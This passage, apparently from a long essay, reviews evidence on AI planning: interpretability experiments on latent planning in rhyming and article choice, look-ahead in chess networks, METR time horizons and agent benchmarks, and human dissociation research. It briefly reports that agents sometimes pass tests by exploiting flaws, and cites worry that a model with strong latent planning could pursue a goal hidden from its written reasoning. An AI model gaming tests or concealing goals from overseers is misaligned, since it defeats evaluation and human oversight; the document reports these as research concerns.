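The information may also have no effect on the words in between. After reading "The capital of Texas", a network may already represent "Austin", and without this representation it might fail to write "Austin" two words later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the representation does not influence the word leading up to "Austin". Pre-caching, in which a network computes something early for later use, is therefore not enough to count as latent planning.

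Researchers use two main kinds of intervention to test for causes. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two slightly different texts and copy the activity at one point from one run into the other. If the output changes to match the run that the activity came from, the activity at that point affects the output. In *steering*, they strengthen or weaken a pattern of activity and let the model continue the text. The right pattern can be hard to find because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore train a second network to break the activity down into *features*, each of which ideally responds to one concept, such as accountants or words that rhyme with "stayed".

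### The couplet about a rabbit

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had set out expecting to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

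The researchers instead found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, from a comparison with a starving animal to a statement about "a powerful habit". So the "rabbit" features met both conditions. When the researchers added a feature for "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. These interventions had an effect only at the line break.

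The researchers also added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. This shows that the model can usually write towards a word that someone else chose, but it is weaker evidence about how often the model chooses a word in advance by itself. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the method may have missed the plan. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short texts.

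Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released the network. Later studies have therefore used open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for latent planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task used sentences like the one about the accountant, where the right article depends on a noun the model has not yet written. All the models did well when the right article was "a", which is more common in English. Only the largest chose "an" in over 80% of the sentences that needed it. The two smallest always wrote "a", and the models in between improved steadily with size.

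The smaller models failed even though they could work out what was coming. In a similar task, there were five dogs, four went away, and the model had to continue from "Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog remained, but they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

The researchers then intervened on features for the planned noun. When they removed these features in sentences that a model had completed correctly, the model became less likely to write "an". When they made the features five times as strong in sentences that a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because a model can write "a" by default.

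The features for "accountant" seem to promote "an" largely through other features that select the article, rather than directly through a close association between the two words. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the noun features again but held all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker.

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues found a similar effect in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the models questions that suggested a particular answer, such as "eye", and steered them towards another, such as "heart". The models then wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. So even small models have some of the mechanisms for this kind of planning, although Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that they often fail to use them without help.

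These results count against the scaling claim, but only for a very short plan, in which the model has to select a noun before writing the article that immediately precedes it.

### Rhymes in open models

To test planning further ahead, Hanna and Ameisen gave the same Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model produced a rhyme about 60% of the time, but mostly without much planning. After it had written most of the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active. These features caused the network to attend to the end of the first line and copy the sound it had to rhyme with.

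When the researchers steered the models towards a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger ones produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. But the models were no more likely to produce the new rhyme after a line they had written under steering than after the original line, so the steered line did not seem to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the largest of these models rarely plans several tokens ahead. The exceptions include a feature for "night" that sometimes became active early enough to produce the whole phrase "in the night".

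Nainani and colleagues gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that met their criteria for planning, and the features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached the last word. Claude planned this kind of couplet, but a model can also write one without any sign of a plan.

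Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They could decode the upcoming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, and did so more successfully in larger models. In ordinary text, their probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on how common each word is.

They then used patching to see whether the models relied on this information. Each pair of first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", so the meaning stayed roughly the same while the rhyme changed. The researchers copied the network's activity from one line to the other, either at the last word or at the line break, and counted how often the model switched to the other rhyme:

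| Model | Switched after patching the last word | Switched after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on information stored at the line break. The other models contained the same kind of information there but kept drawing on the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui suggest that this information might accumulate when the network attends to the previous word and never be used later.

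In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the last word to the line break about halfway through the network's layers. Five *attention heads*, which copy information from one position in the text to another, transferred most of it. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, and at the most influential layer, success rates ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. It also measured only the rhyme, so it did not test whether the model chose the preceding words to set up the rhyme.

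### Why the studies seem to disagree

Maar and colleagues also studied couplets, and they describe implicit planning, their term for latent planning, as a universal mechanism, present even in models with one billion parameters. Their findings about what happens inside the networks largely match Ma and Rui's, although this description looks incompatible with Ma and Rui's results.

To steer a model, Maar and colleagues averaged its activity over many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to its activity at a single token. In one example, the model followed a first line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "night", its second line ended in "bathed in a golden light".

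Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The Gemma 3 27B result matches Ma and Rui's finding for that model. They did not test any Gemma 2 models.

The studies differ mainly in what they count as evidence of a plan. Changing the network's activity at the word "fright" is much like replacing the word, so even a model that improvises, looking back for a rhyme at the last moment, would switch to the new rhyme. If changing the activity at the line break changes the rhyme, that is better evidence, because it means the model has prepared something in advance, though this may be only the sound to rhyme with.

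The studies test for different kinds of planning. Nainani and colleagues looked for features that promote a specific later word, such as "habit". Maar and colleagues mostly measured whether the model ended its line with any word from the intended group of rhymes. A model that had selected a rhyme sound but not yet a word would fail the first test but could pass the second.

The more persuasive evidence that all these models plan comes from the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to supply a new ending. For example, a model might see "And stood for years, enduring every" without the earlier line that ended in "brick". For every model, the new ending belonged to the original rhyme group more often than chance would predict, so the models must have prepared for the rhyme earlier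 in the second line. Lines written while a model was steered toward a different rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one, so a shared topic is unlikely to explain the result.

This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's finding that steered lines did not prepare for the new rhyme, but their model was still being steered when it produced the last word. If steering strongly affected that word by itself, it could have hidden any effect of the rest of the line. Their rule for identifying each rhyme's features also missed many of them, while an average difference in activity includes anything that distinguishes the two rhymes.

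Another possibility is that models prepare for the rhyme only in the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that account for most of the effect of steering in the couplets they examined. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually influence word choice only near its end. A model that starts preparing three words before the rhyme could pass the test with the missing ending while showing little sign of planning the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen's example of "in the night" fits this explanation.

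The models themselves probably differ as well. Size helps explain why Gemma-2-2B improvised, but it can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-70B did not use the line break, even though it has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B, which did. Ma and Rui do not know which difference in design or training is responsible.

### Plans in computer code

Nainani and colleagues applied their test to 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. They judged that the model planned in 13 problems and improvised in 11, and couldn't classify the rest.

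In one problem, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. The programming language Python counts from zero, so the program needs a "1" to refer to the second item. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program sorted by the wrong item. So the comma depended on a number that the model would only write several tokens later.

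Another example is harder to interpret. The model had to calculate a number from a formula containing "n+2", and a feature for the "2" was already active at the word "find" in the description of the problem. Suppressing that feature made the model abandon the correct formula. The feature may represent a plan to write "2", or something about the problem that helps the model recall the formula. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some of their features seem to respond to several unrelated things.

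The version of the model without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvised problems but only seven of the 13 planned ones. If planning made no difference, the chance of all six failures falling among the planned problems would be only about 1%. The planned problems may just have been harder, but the untuned model's mistakes suggest that it could already prepare for a later token and sometimes prepared for the wrong one. In the problem with the formula, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, the model wrote the correct formula.

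### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Games are a better place to look for planning in the ordinary sense, because a good move often depends on what the player will do next. Chess programs usually find such moves by searching through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with the search switched off, so that the network outputs a move from a given position in a single pass.

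The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version could not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates with a rook. The knight move looks bad unless the player foresees the rook move. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

The researchers first tested whether the network used information about the third move when choosing the first. Leela's network has a separate representation for each square of the board, which makes this test easier than in a language model. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and copied the resulting activity into the original run one square at a time. Copying the activity at the square where the third move would end reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%.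 The most influential of the unrelated squares would lower it to about 37%.

One attention head often carried information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. When the researchers set only this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, the effect in over 10% of the puzzles was large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights instead of Leela's learned ones.

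Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network also uses information about the fifth move and, much more weakly, the seventh. The seventh move is the player's fourth, counting the one they are about to make. The effects varied a lot between types of position, and some were stronger when the sequence ended in checkmate.

Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compared different options. Cruz examined 609 puzzles with two good first moves. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it compared where each option leads. However, Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching, in which the network has learned to recognise arrangements of pieces that usually make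 a certain sequence work, without working through the sequence.

Looking ahead does not guarantee a good move either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which Leela's network stops favoring the right first move, even though it finds the player's later moves once the correct earlier moves have been played. The study attributes this to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. A bad choice is therefore weak evidence that a network didn't look ahead.

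A network that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning provides similar evidence. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Nainani and colleagues report that Bush and colleagues found patterns inside the network that encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle.

Chess and Sokoban may encourage look-ahead more than ordinary text does. The version of Leela's network in these studies learned from games in which an earlier version had searched for good moves, so it had to imitate the results of a search. A language model can predict most words well without predicting how the sentence will end.

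### From a few words to a few days

These experiments are a good answer to Newport's argument that a language model can't take account of the future because information goes through its layers only once. At the line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word it would write at the end of the next line and used it to choose the words in between, though that word was only seven words away.

Planning a project that lasts several days is very different, because the planner has to keep a goal in mind through interruptions, respond to unpredictable results, and change the plan when it stops working. Leela's network does not even have to store its plan from one move to the next. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied takes only the current board as input, so it calculates its next move from scratch after the opponent replies.

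Llama-3.1-70B doesn't store a rhyme at the line break, but it could still be good at long tasks, because a model can write its plan down instead. Writing plans down let the models in Xu and colleagues' path-finding experiments look much further ahead.

The short reach of latent plans matters for safety because people can read a plan that a model writes down. Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model with strong latent planning could pursue a goal without revealing it in its written reasoning. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3, but the largest model they examined internally had only 14 billion parameters. They also think reinforcement learning may encourage models to plan more, because a model that has to continue after writing the wrong article benefits more from choosing the noun first.

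## Observations of AI agents on long tasks

Researchers give AI agents long tasks and record how often they succeed, to test whether models that write down their plans can finish jobs that take a person all day. A failure alone doesn't show whether the agent lacked planning ability, knowledge or skill with tools.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t minutes, the probability that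 the agent completes it is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}$$

H is the 50% time horizon, because P is one half when t equals H. The number β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 200 minutes and β is 1, the agent completes 80% of 50-minute tasks and 20% of 800-minute tasks.

A model with a time horizon of 12 hours doesn't necessarily look 12 hours ahead when it chooses an action. It doesn't work for 12 hours either, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they need fewer actions. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Reliability and recovery from mistakes belong to plan execution more than to plan formation.

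METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault. The agent has to remember what it has already tried, but it may never need to plan a long sequence of actions in advance.

### The latest values

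In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, added in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements above that length unreliable.

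The set had too few tasks that these models failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which uses much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

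Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the same update found models weak at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task tests only planning, but designing a test requires deciding what is worth finding out, which the instructions for most of METR's older tasks had already specified.

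### Horizons compared with general capability

If the scaling claim is right, each further doubling of the time horizon should take a larger gain in general capability. The general scores in the Epoch Capabilities Index make a rough check possible. Epoch AI designed the index to be linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The index gives GPT-4 125.8, GPT-5 150.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 155.6. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166. Counting a working week as 40 hours, the comparison looks like this:

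| From | To | Index points gained | Doublings of the horizon | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-5 | 24.2 | 5.93 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | 1.75 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-6 Astra | 10.4 | 1.74 | 6.0 |

Over the whole period, each doubling of the time horizon came with a rise of about 4.3 points on Epoch's index, compared with about five when Epoch launched it. So on these software tasks, time horizons have not fallen behind general capability.

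The apparent start of a slowdown in the last row depends on an uncertain estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon. If the true horizon was six hours, which is within the confidence interval, the last two rows would be 7.5 and 3.8, which would suggest a speedup instead.

METR also changed its method between these measurements. The values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 used here predate its March 2026 correction of a statistical mistake, and the figure for Astra comes from the new set of tasks. The correction doesn't help the scaling claim, because *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026), written after it, puts GPT-5 at about three hours, and a lower starting point makes the growth to Opus 4.6 look faster.

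Doublings may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. About half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell in this easy stretch, so the later doublings are more impressive than they look in the table.

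The comparison may also be partly circular, because Epoch AI described a group of benchmarks that included METR's horizons as inputs to the index. The index accepts only scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch would have to convert the horizons from minutes before using them, and one benchmark among dozens would have little effect. A bigger problem is that the index includes other tests of software engineering, so training a model heavily on coding raises both its index score and its METR horizon, whether or not its planning in general improves.

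### Why 50% and 80% horizons differ so much

METR also publishes the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. If long tasks failed only because of random slips at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 divided by ln 0.8). For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. With a constant rate of slips and the same 50% horizon, Opus 4.5 would have completed about 94% of 27-minute tasks, not 80%. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. Both models' figures come from METR's older set of tasks.

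The most likely explanation is that how long a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips would not produce this pattern. If a model has an even chance of succeeding at a task, six attempts will all turn out the same way only about 3% of the time. Many of GPT-5's failures therefore came from something it consistently could not do, such as a technique it lacked or a bad plan it produced on every attempt. A few such tasks among the short ones are enough to lower the 80% horizon.

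The flat stretch that Fithian found could add to the effect. If tasks of 5 and 25 minutes are almost equally hard for a model, a slight difference in skill can move its 80% horizon from 5 minutes to 25. Recovering from mistakes would also widen the gap, because when an agent repairs most of its errors, its success rate falls less as tasks get longer. Some of the ratio is probably noise, since METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to about 21 hours.

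The wide gap between the two horizons is evidence against a single cut-off in how far ahead models can plan. With such a cut-off, we would expect models to do well up to some task length and then fail abruptly, which would put the two horizons close together. The gap is still consistent with cut-offs at different lengths in different tasks, because averaging over many tasks would smooth them into a gradual decline.

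Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. The 80% horizons of earlier models supported him, rising only from 20 minutes for o3 to 25 for GPT-5 and 27 for Opus 4.5 while the 50% horizon roughly tripled. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

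### Weeks of coding and simulated workplaces

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch and METR, gives agents much more time. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), an agent works alone for weeks at a time to rebuild a real program from scratch, and some of the programs have tens of thousands of lines. By July 2026, the best model had scored 56%. An agent probably couldn't do this without keeping track of its goal over a very long series of actions. However, the existing program specifies the goal in detail, and the agent never has to decide whether the program is worth building.

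In another of Epoch's benchmarks, models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, and Epoch saw little evidence that they improved with practice. An agent that doesn't learn from its attempts can still do well when its initial understanding of the task is roughly right, but over months of work in an unfamiliar setting, its plans would keep relying on the same mistaken assumptions.

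Simulated businesses are a harder test because the agent has to work out which information matters. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. It covers 11 fields and has a default time limit of eight hours. In the finance test, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in around 2,000 files. The best model scored 12% overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

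12% is strikingly low compared with a time horizon of a working week. The agents may have planned badly, but they may also have missed a crucial file or lacked a lawyer's expertise. SemiAnalysis notes that safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. GDPx is good evidence that long horizons on software tasks do not carry over to office work, but much weaker evidence of why.

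ShellBench tests agents on personal errands that take several steps, in a simulated setting with emails, calendars, receipts and chats, some of them out of date. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the best model, succeeded in all three attempts on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of attempts, and in another they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%.

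The school run resembles the errands that Shallice and Burgess's patients forgot when nothing reminded them. The patients could recall their instructions, but an agent may never have read the message about school, or may have read it without noticing that it clashed with the new plan. Researchers could tell these cases apart by checking whether the agent opened the message and then asking it what it had to do that afternoon.

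### What OpenAI reports about its own research

OpenAI has published figures on how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. They are self-reported, and outsiders can't check them. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, the estimated success rates are:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
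| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents still failed or needed a person on about two thirds of the longer tasks. But their success rate on these tasks rose by almost as many percentage points as on the shorter ones, and by more in proportion. If agents were improving only at the shorter tasks, the gap in success rates would have grown much more.

Some of the improvement may come from the choice of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. People who have learned what agents do well will delegate more of those tasks, and the success rate will rise even if the agents don't improve.

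Drawing a curve like METR's through OpenAI's two October figures gives a 50% horizon of just over two hours, up from about 50 minutes in March. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, but a curve drawn through two points is unreliable so far from the data.

Naam reaches a similar conclusion from the companies' data. He estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and calculates that forecasts from Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times too long for those workplaces. Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. Its professionals are new to each task, and an expert who knew the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the forecasts three or four times too long, perhaps because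 of vague instructions, missing context or poor judgement about what to do next.

The breakdown by type of work hints that agents have trouble with planning. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but on only 35% of those that involved launching it. Monitoring needs little planning because it mostly means watching for known signs of trouble. Yet the lowest figure, 25%, was for writing code for the systems that run finished models, where technical difficulty could explain the failures just as well. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists planning experiments, research judgement and software quality among the things that agents still do badly.

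OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue, so the claim is mostly about carrying out work that somebody else has defined.

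METR has tried to measure how well agents use larger budgets on an open-ended problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

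Agents in METR's earlier tests were also often quicker than people at cheap, simple tasks, but fell behind as budgets grew. This is some of the better evidence for the claim that planning lags in AI agents, because the agents had to decide what to try next over a long project. But the estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and an agent with unoriginal ideas would show the same pattern however well it planned.

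### Agents that keep stating a plan

Success rates don't show how agents work. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for stable habits in records of agents at work. They analysed 27,803 runs from 80 models, sampled from a larger set of 345,667 runs. Another language model labelled each step, for example as planning, analysing or evaluating. The researchers then adjusted for the task and the supporting software, and applied factor analysis to the habits that recurred across tasks and distinguished one model from another.

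Two factors accounted for 78% of the variation in the habits of action that remained. A model that scores high on the larger factor, called "planful", writes out its next action at almost every step and returns to planning after it has evaluated a result or made a decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, and GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-mini scored lowest. The planful score correlated at 0.38 with success and at 0.42 with release date, so newer models tend to plan more visibly.

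Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly helps agents succeed, but release date may explain part of the correlation, as it does with benchmark scores. If release date correlated with success at 0.6, for example, holding release date constant would lower the correlation between planfulness and success to about 0.18.

The score also measures how often a model states a plan, not whether the plan is good. A model that makes one sound plan at the start and then carries it out in long batches of commands gets a low score. GPT-5.1 worked roughly like this in one of the researchers' examples. Almost every OpenAI model scored below average, but this might reflect how much of their reasoning was recorded as much as how they plan. Researchers could test whether stating plans helps by instructing one model to restate its plan at every step in half of its runs and comparing the results with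 the other half.

### The effect of supporting software and scoring

The program that lets a model act as an agent can also do part of the planning, for instance by showing the model a list of unfinished tasks. Marcus thinks that much of the recent progress comes from these programs and tools. When METR moved five models to a different testing system, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon went from 122 to 164 minutes and GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0, but only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under one system than the other. The effect was larger in ShellBench. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% with one program and 38.1% with another, and GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 with the first but not with the second. Rankings of models on long tasks may therefore depend on which program the tester chose.

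METR's original tasks also largely lacked the conditions under which people most need to plan ahead. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involved no other agents to cooperate or compete with, seldom required rationing a scarce resource, and rarely penalized mistakes. If an agent can undo any step without losing anything, it can succeed by trying things until something works.

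Scores also depend on how testers treat agents that cheat. An agent sometimes passes by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the job. METR searches for these runs with language models and keywords, and human reviewers decide how to score them. Small changes in success rate matter because the curves are so shallow. If the reviewers' decisions lowered Opus 4.5's success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes from 50% to 45%, its time horizon would fall to about 3 hours 25 minutes. Counting these runs as failures makes sense for someone who wants the work done, but less clearly for someone measuring planning, because an agent that finds a way to exploit the test and takes the steps in the right order may have planned well.

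## What human dissociations can and cannot show about AI

AI agents often fail long tasks they know a great deal about, so several writers have compared them to patients with frontal lobe damage. The comparison assumes that studying these patients can show how mental functions are divided between separate parts of the mind, but psychologists have long disagreed about when it can.

### What one patient shows, and what two can add

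A single dissociation is weak evidence that two abilities depend on separate processes, because one task may demand more than the other. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but can't run. Both activities use the same knee, but running puts more strain on it. EVR and the patients whom Shallice and Burgess tested may likewise have struggled with everyday life because it demands more than an IQ test does.

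This objection does not refute the possibility claim. The person with the bad knee can walk but not run, even though nobody has a separate body part for running. Similarly, a person could reason well and plan badly even if both abilities used the same parts of the brain. The objection matters for the further conclusion, drawn from the patients, that planning has a system of its own.

The gap between a patient's scores also has to be real. *Wanted* (2003), a paper on statistical criteria for single cases, criticises the common practice of treating the average and spread of a small comparison group as exact. Suppose researchers test nine healthy people, as in the original Multiple Errands study, and call a patient impaired if they score more than 1.64 standard deviations below the group's average. The researchers expect to misclassify 5% of healthy people but will misclassify about 8%, because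 nine people give only a rough estimate of the average and spread among healthy people.

A double dissociation is stronger evidence. If running only demands more of the knee than walking, nobody should be able to run but not walk. Yet two patients can seem to show opposite patterns when they differ only in how much damage they have. Suppose patient A scores 90 on reasoning and 60 on errands, while patient B scores 30 and 50. Each does better on a different test, but A scores higher than B on both. This could happen if errand scores drop early and then level off as damage increases, while reasoning scores hold up for longer and then collapse.

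Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* reports that Shallice warned in 1988 against inferring separate modules from such a pattern. The evidence would be stronger if A did better than B at reasoning and B did better than A at errands, because if both tasks drew on one shared resource, whoever had more of it would do at least as well as the other on both.

Even that result can come from a single process if both too much and too little of it are harmful. One patient might hold on to each goal so firmly that they finish long jobs but can't switch between tasks, while another holds on so loosely that they switch easily but abandon long jobs. Each does better than the other at one task, but they differ only in how firmly they hold on to goals. In 1988, Dunn and Kirsner described a stricter pattern, the *reversed association*, which Kadlec and van Rooij call sufficient to infer at least two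 processes. Scores on the two tasks have to move in opposite directions in one comparison, as with these two patients, and in the same direction in another. A third patient who did worse than the first at both tasks would complete the pattern. Firmness alone shouldn't explain that patient's scores, because a change in firmness that hurts one task should help the other.

### Plaut's damaged network

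*Double dissociation without modularity*, a 1995 paper by the psychologist David Plaut, examines damage to an artificial network that reads words aloud. The network turns a word's letters into a representation of its meaning, then turns that representation into sounds. It had learned 20 concrete words, such as "tart", and 20 abstract words, such as "tact". Each concrete word had more features of meaning than an abstract one. A small group of *clean-up units* exchanged signals with the units for meaning and corrected errors in their pattern of activity.

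Removing connections that lead from the letters mainly impaired abstract words. Severe damage to the connections with the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. The table compares typical results for this network with two patients whom Bullinaria describes:

| Reader | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Patient PW | 67% | 13% |
| Network without 20% of the connections from the letters | 53% | 25% |
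| Patient CAV | 36% | 55% |
| Network without 70% of the connections to the clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

The two damaged networks pass the test that patients A and B failed, because each is better than the other at one kind of word. Yet the original network used all its connections for both concrete and abstract words. A neurologist who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that the brain has a separate module for each. The clean-up units helped a lot with concrete words, which have many features, so the network could still handle those words after damage elsewhere. The units helped little with abstract words, so the network could handle those without them.

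Bullinaria thinks this result is less radical than it sounds. The two sets of connections do different jobs, so whether the network lacks modules depends on the definition of "module". In his own experiments, networks that distributed processing evenly over many units produced only single dissociations, as long as he controlled for how often each item appeared in training. Networks with few units sometimes produced double dissociations by accident, because a single unit could matter so much that it acted as a module.

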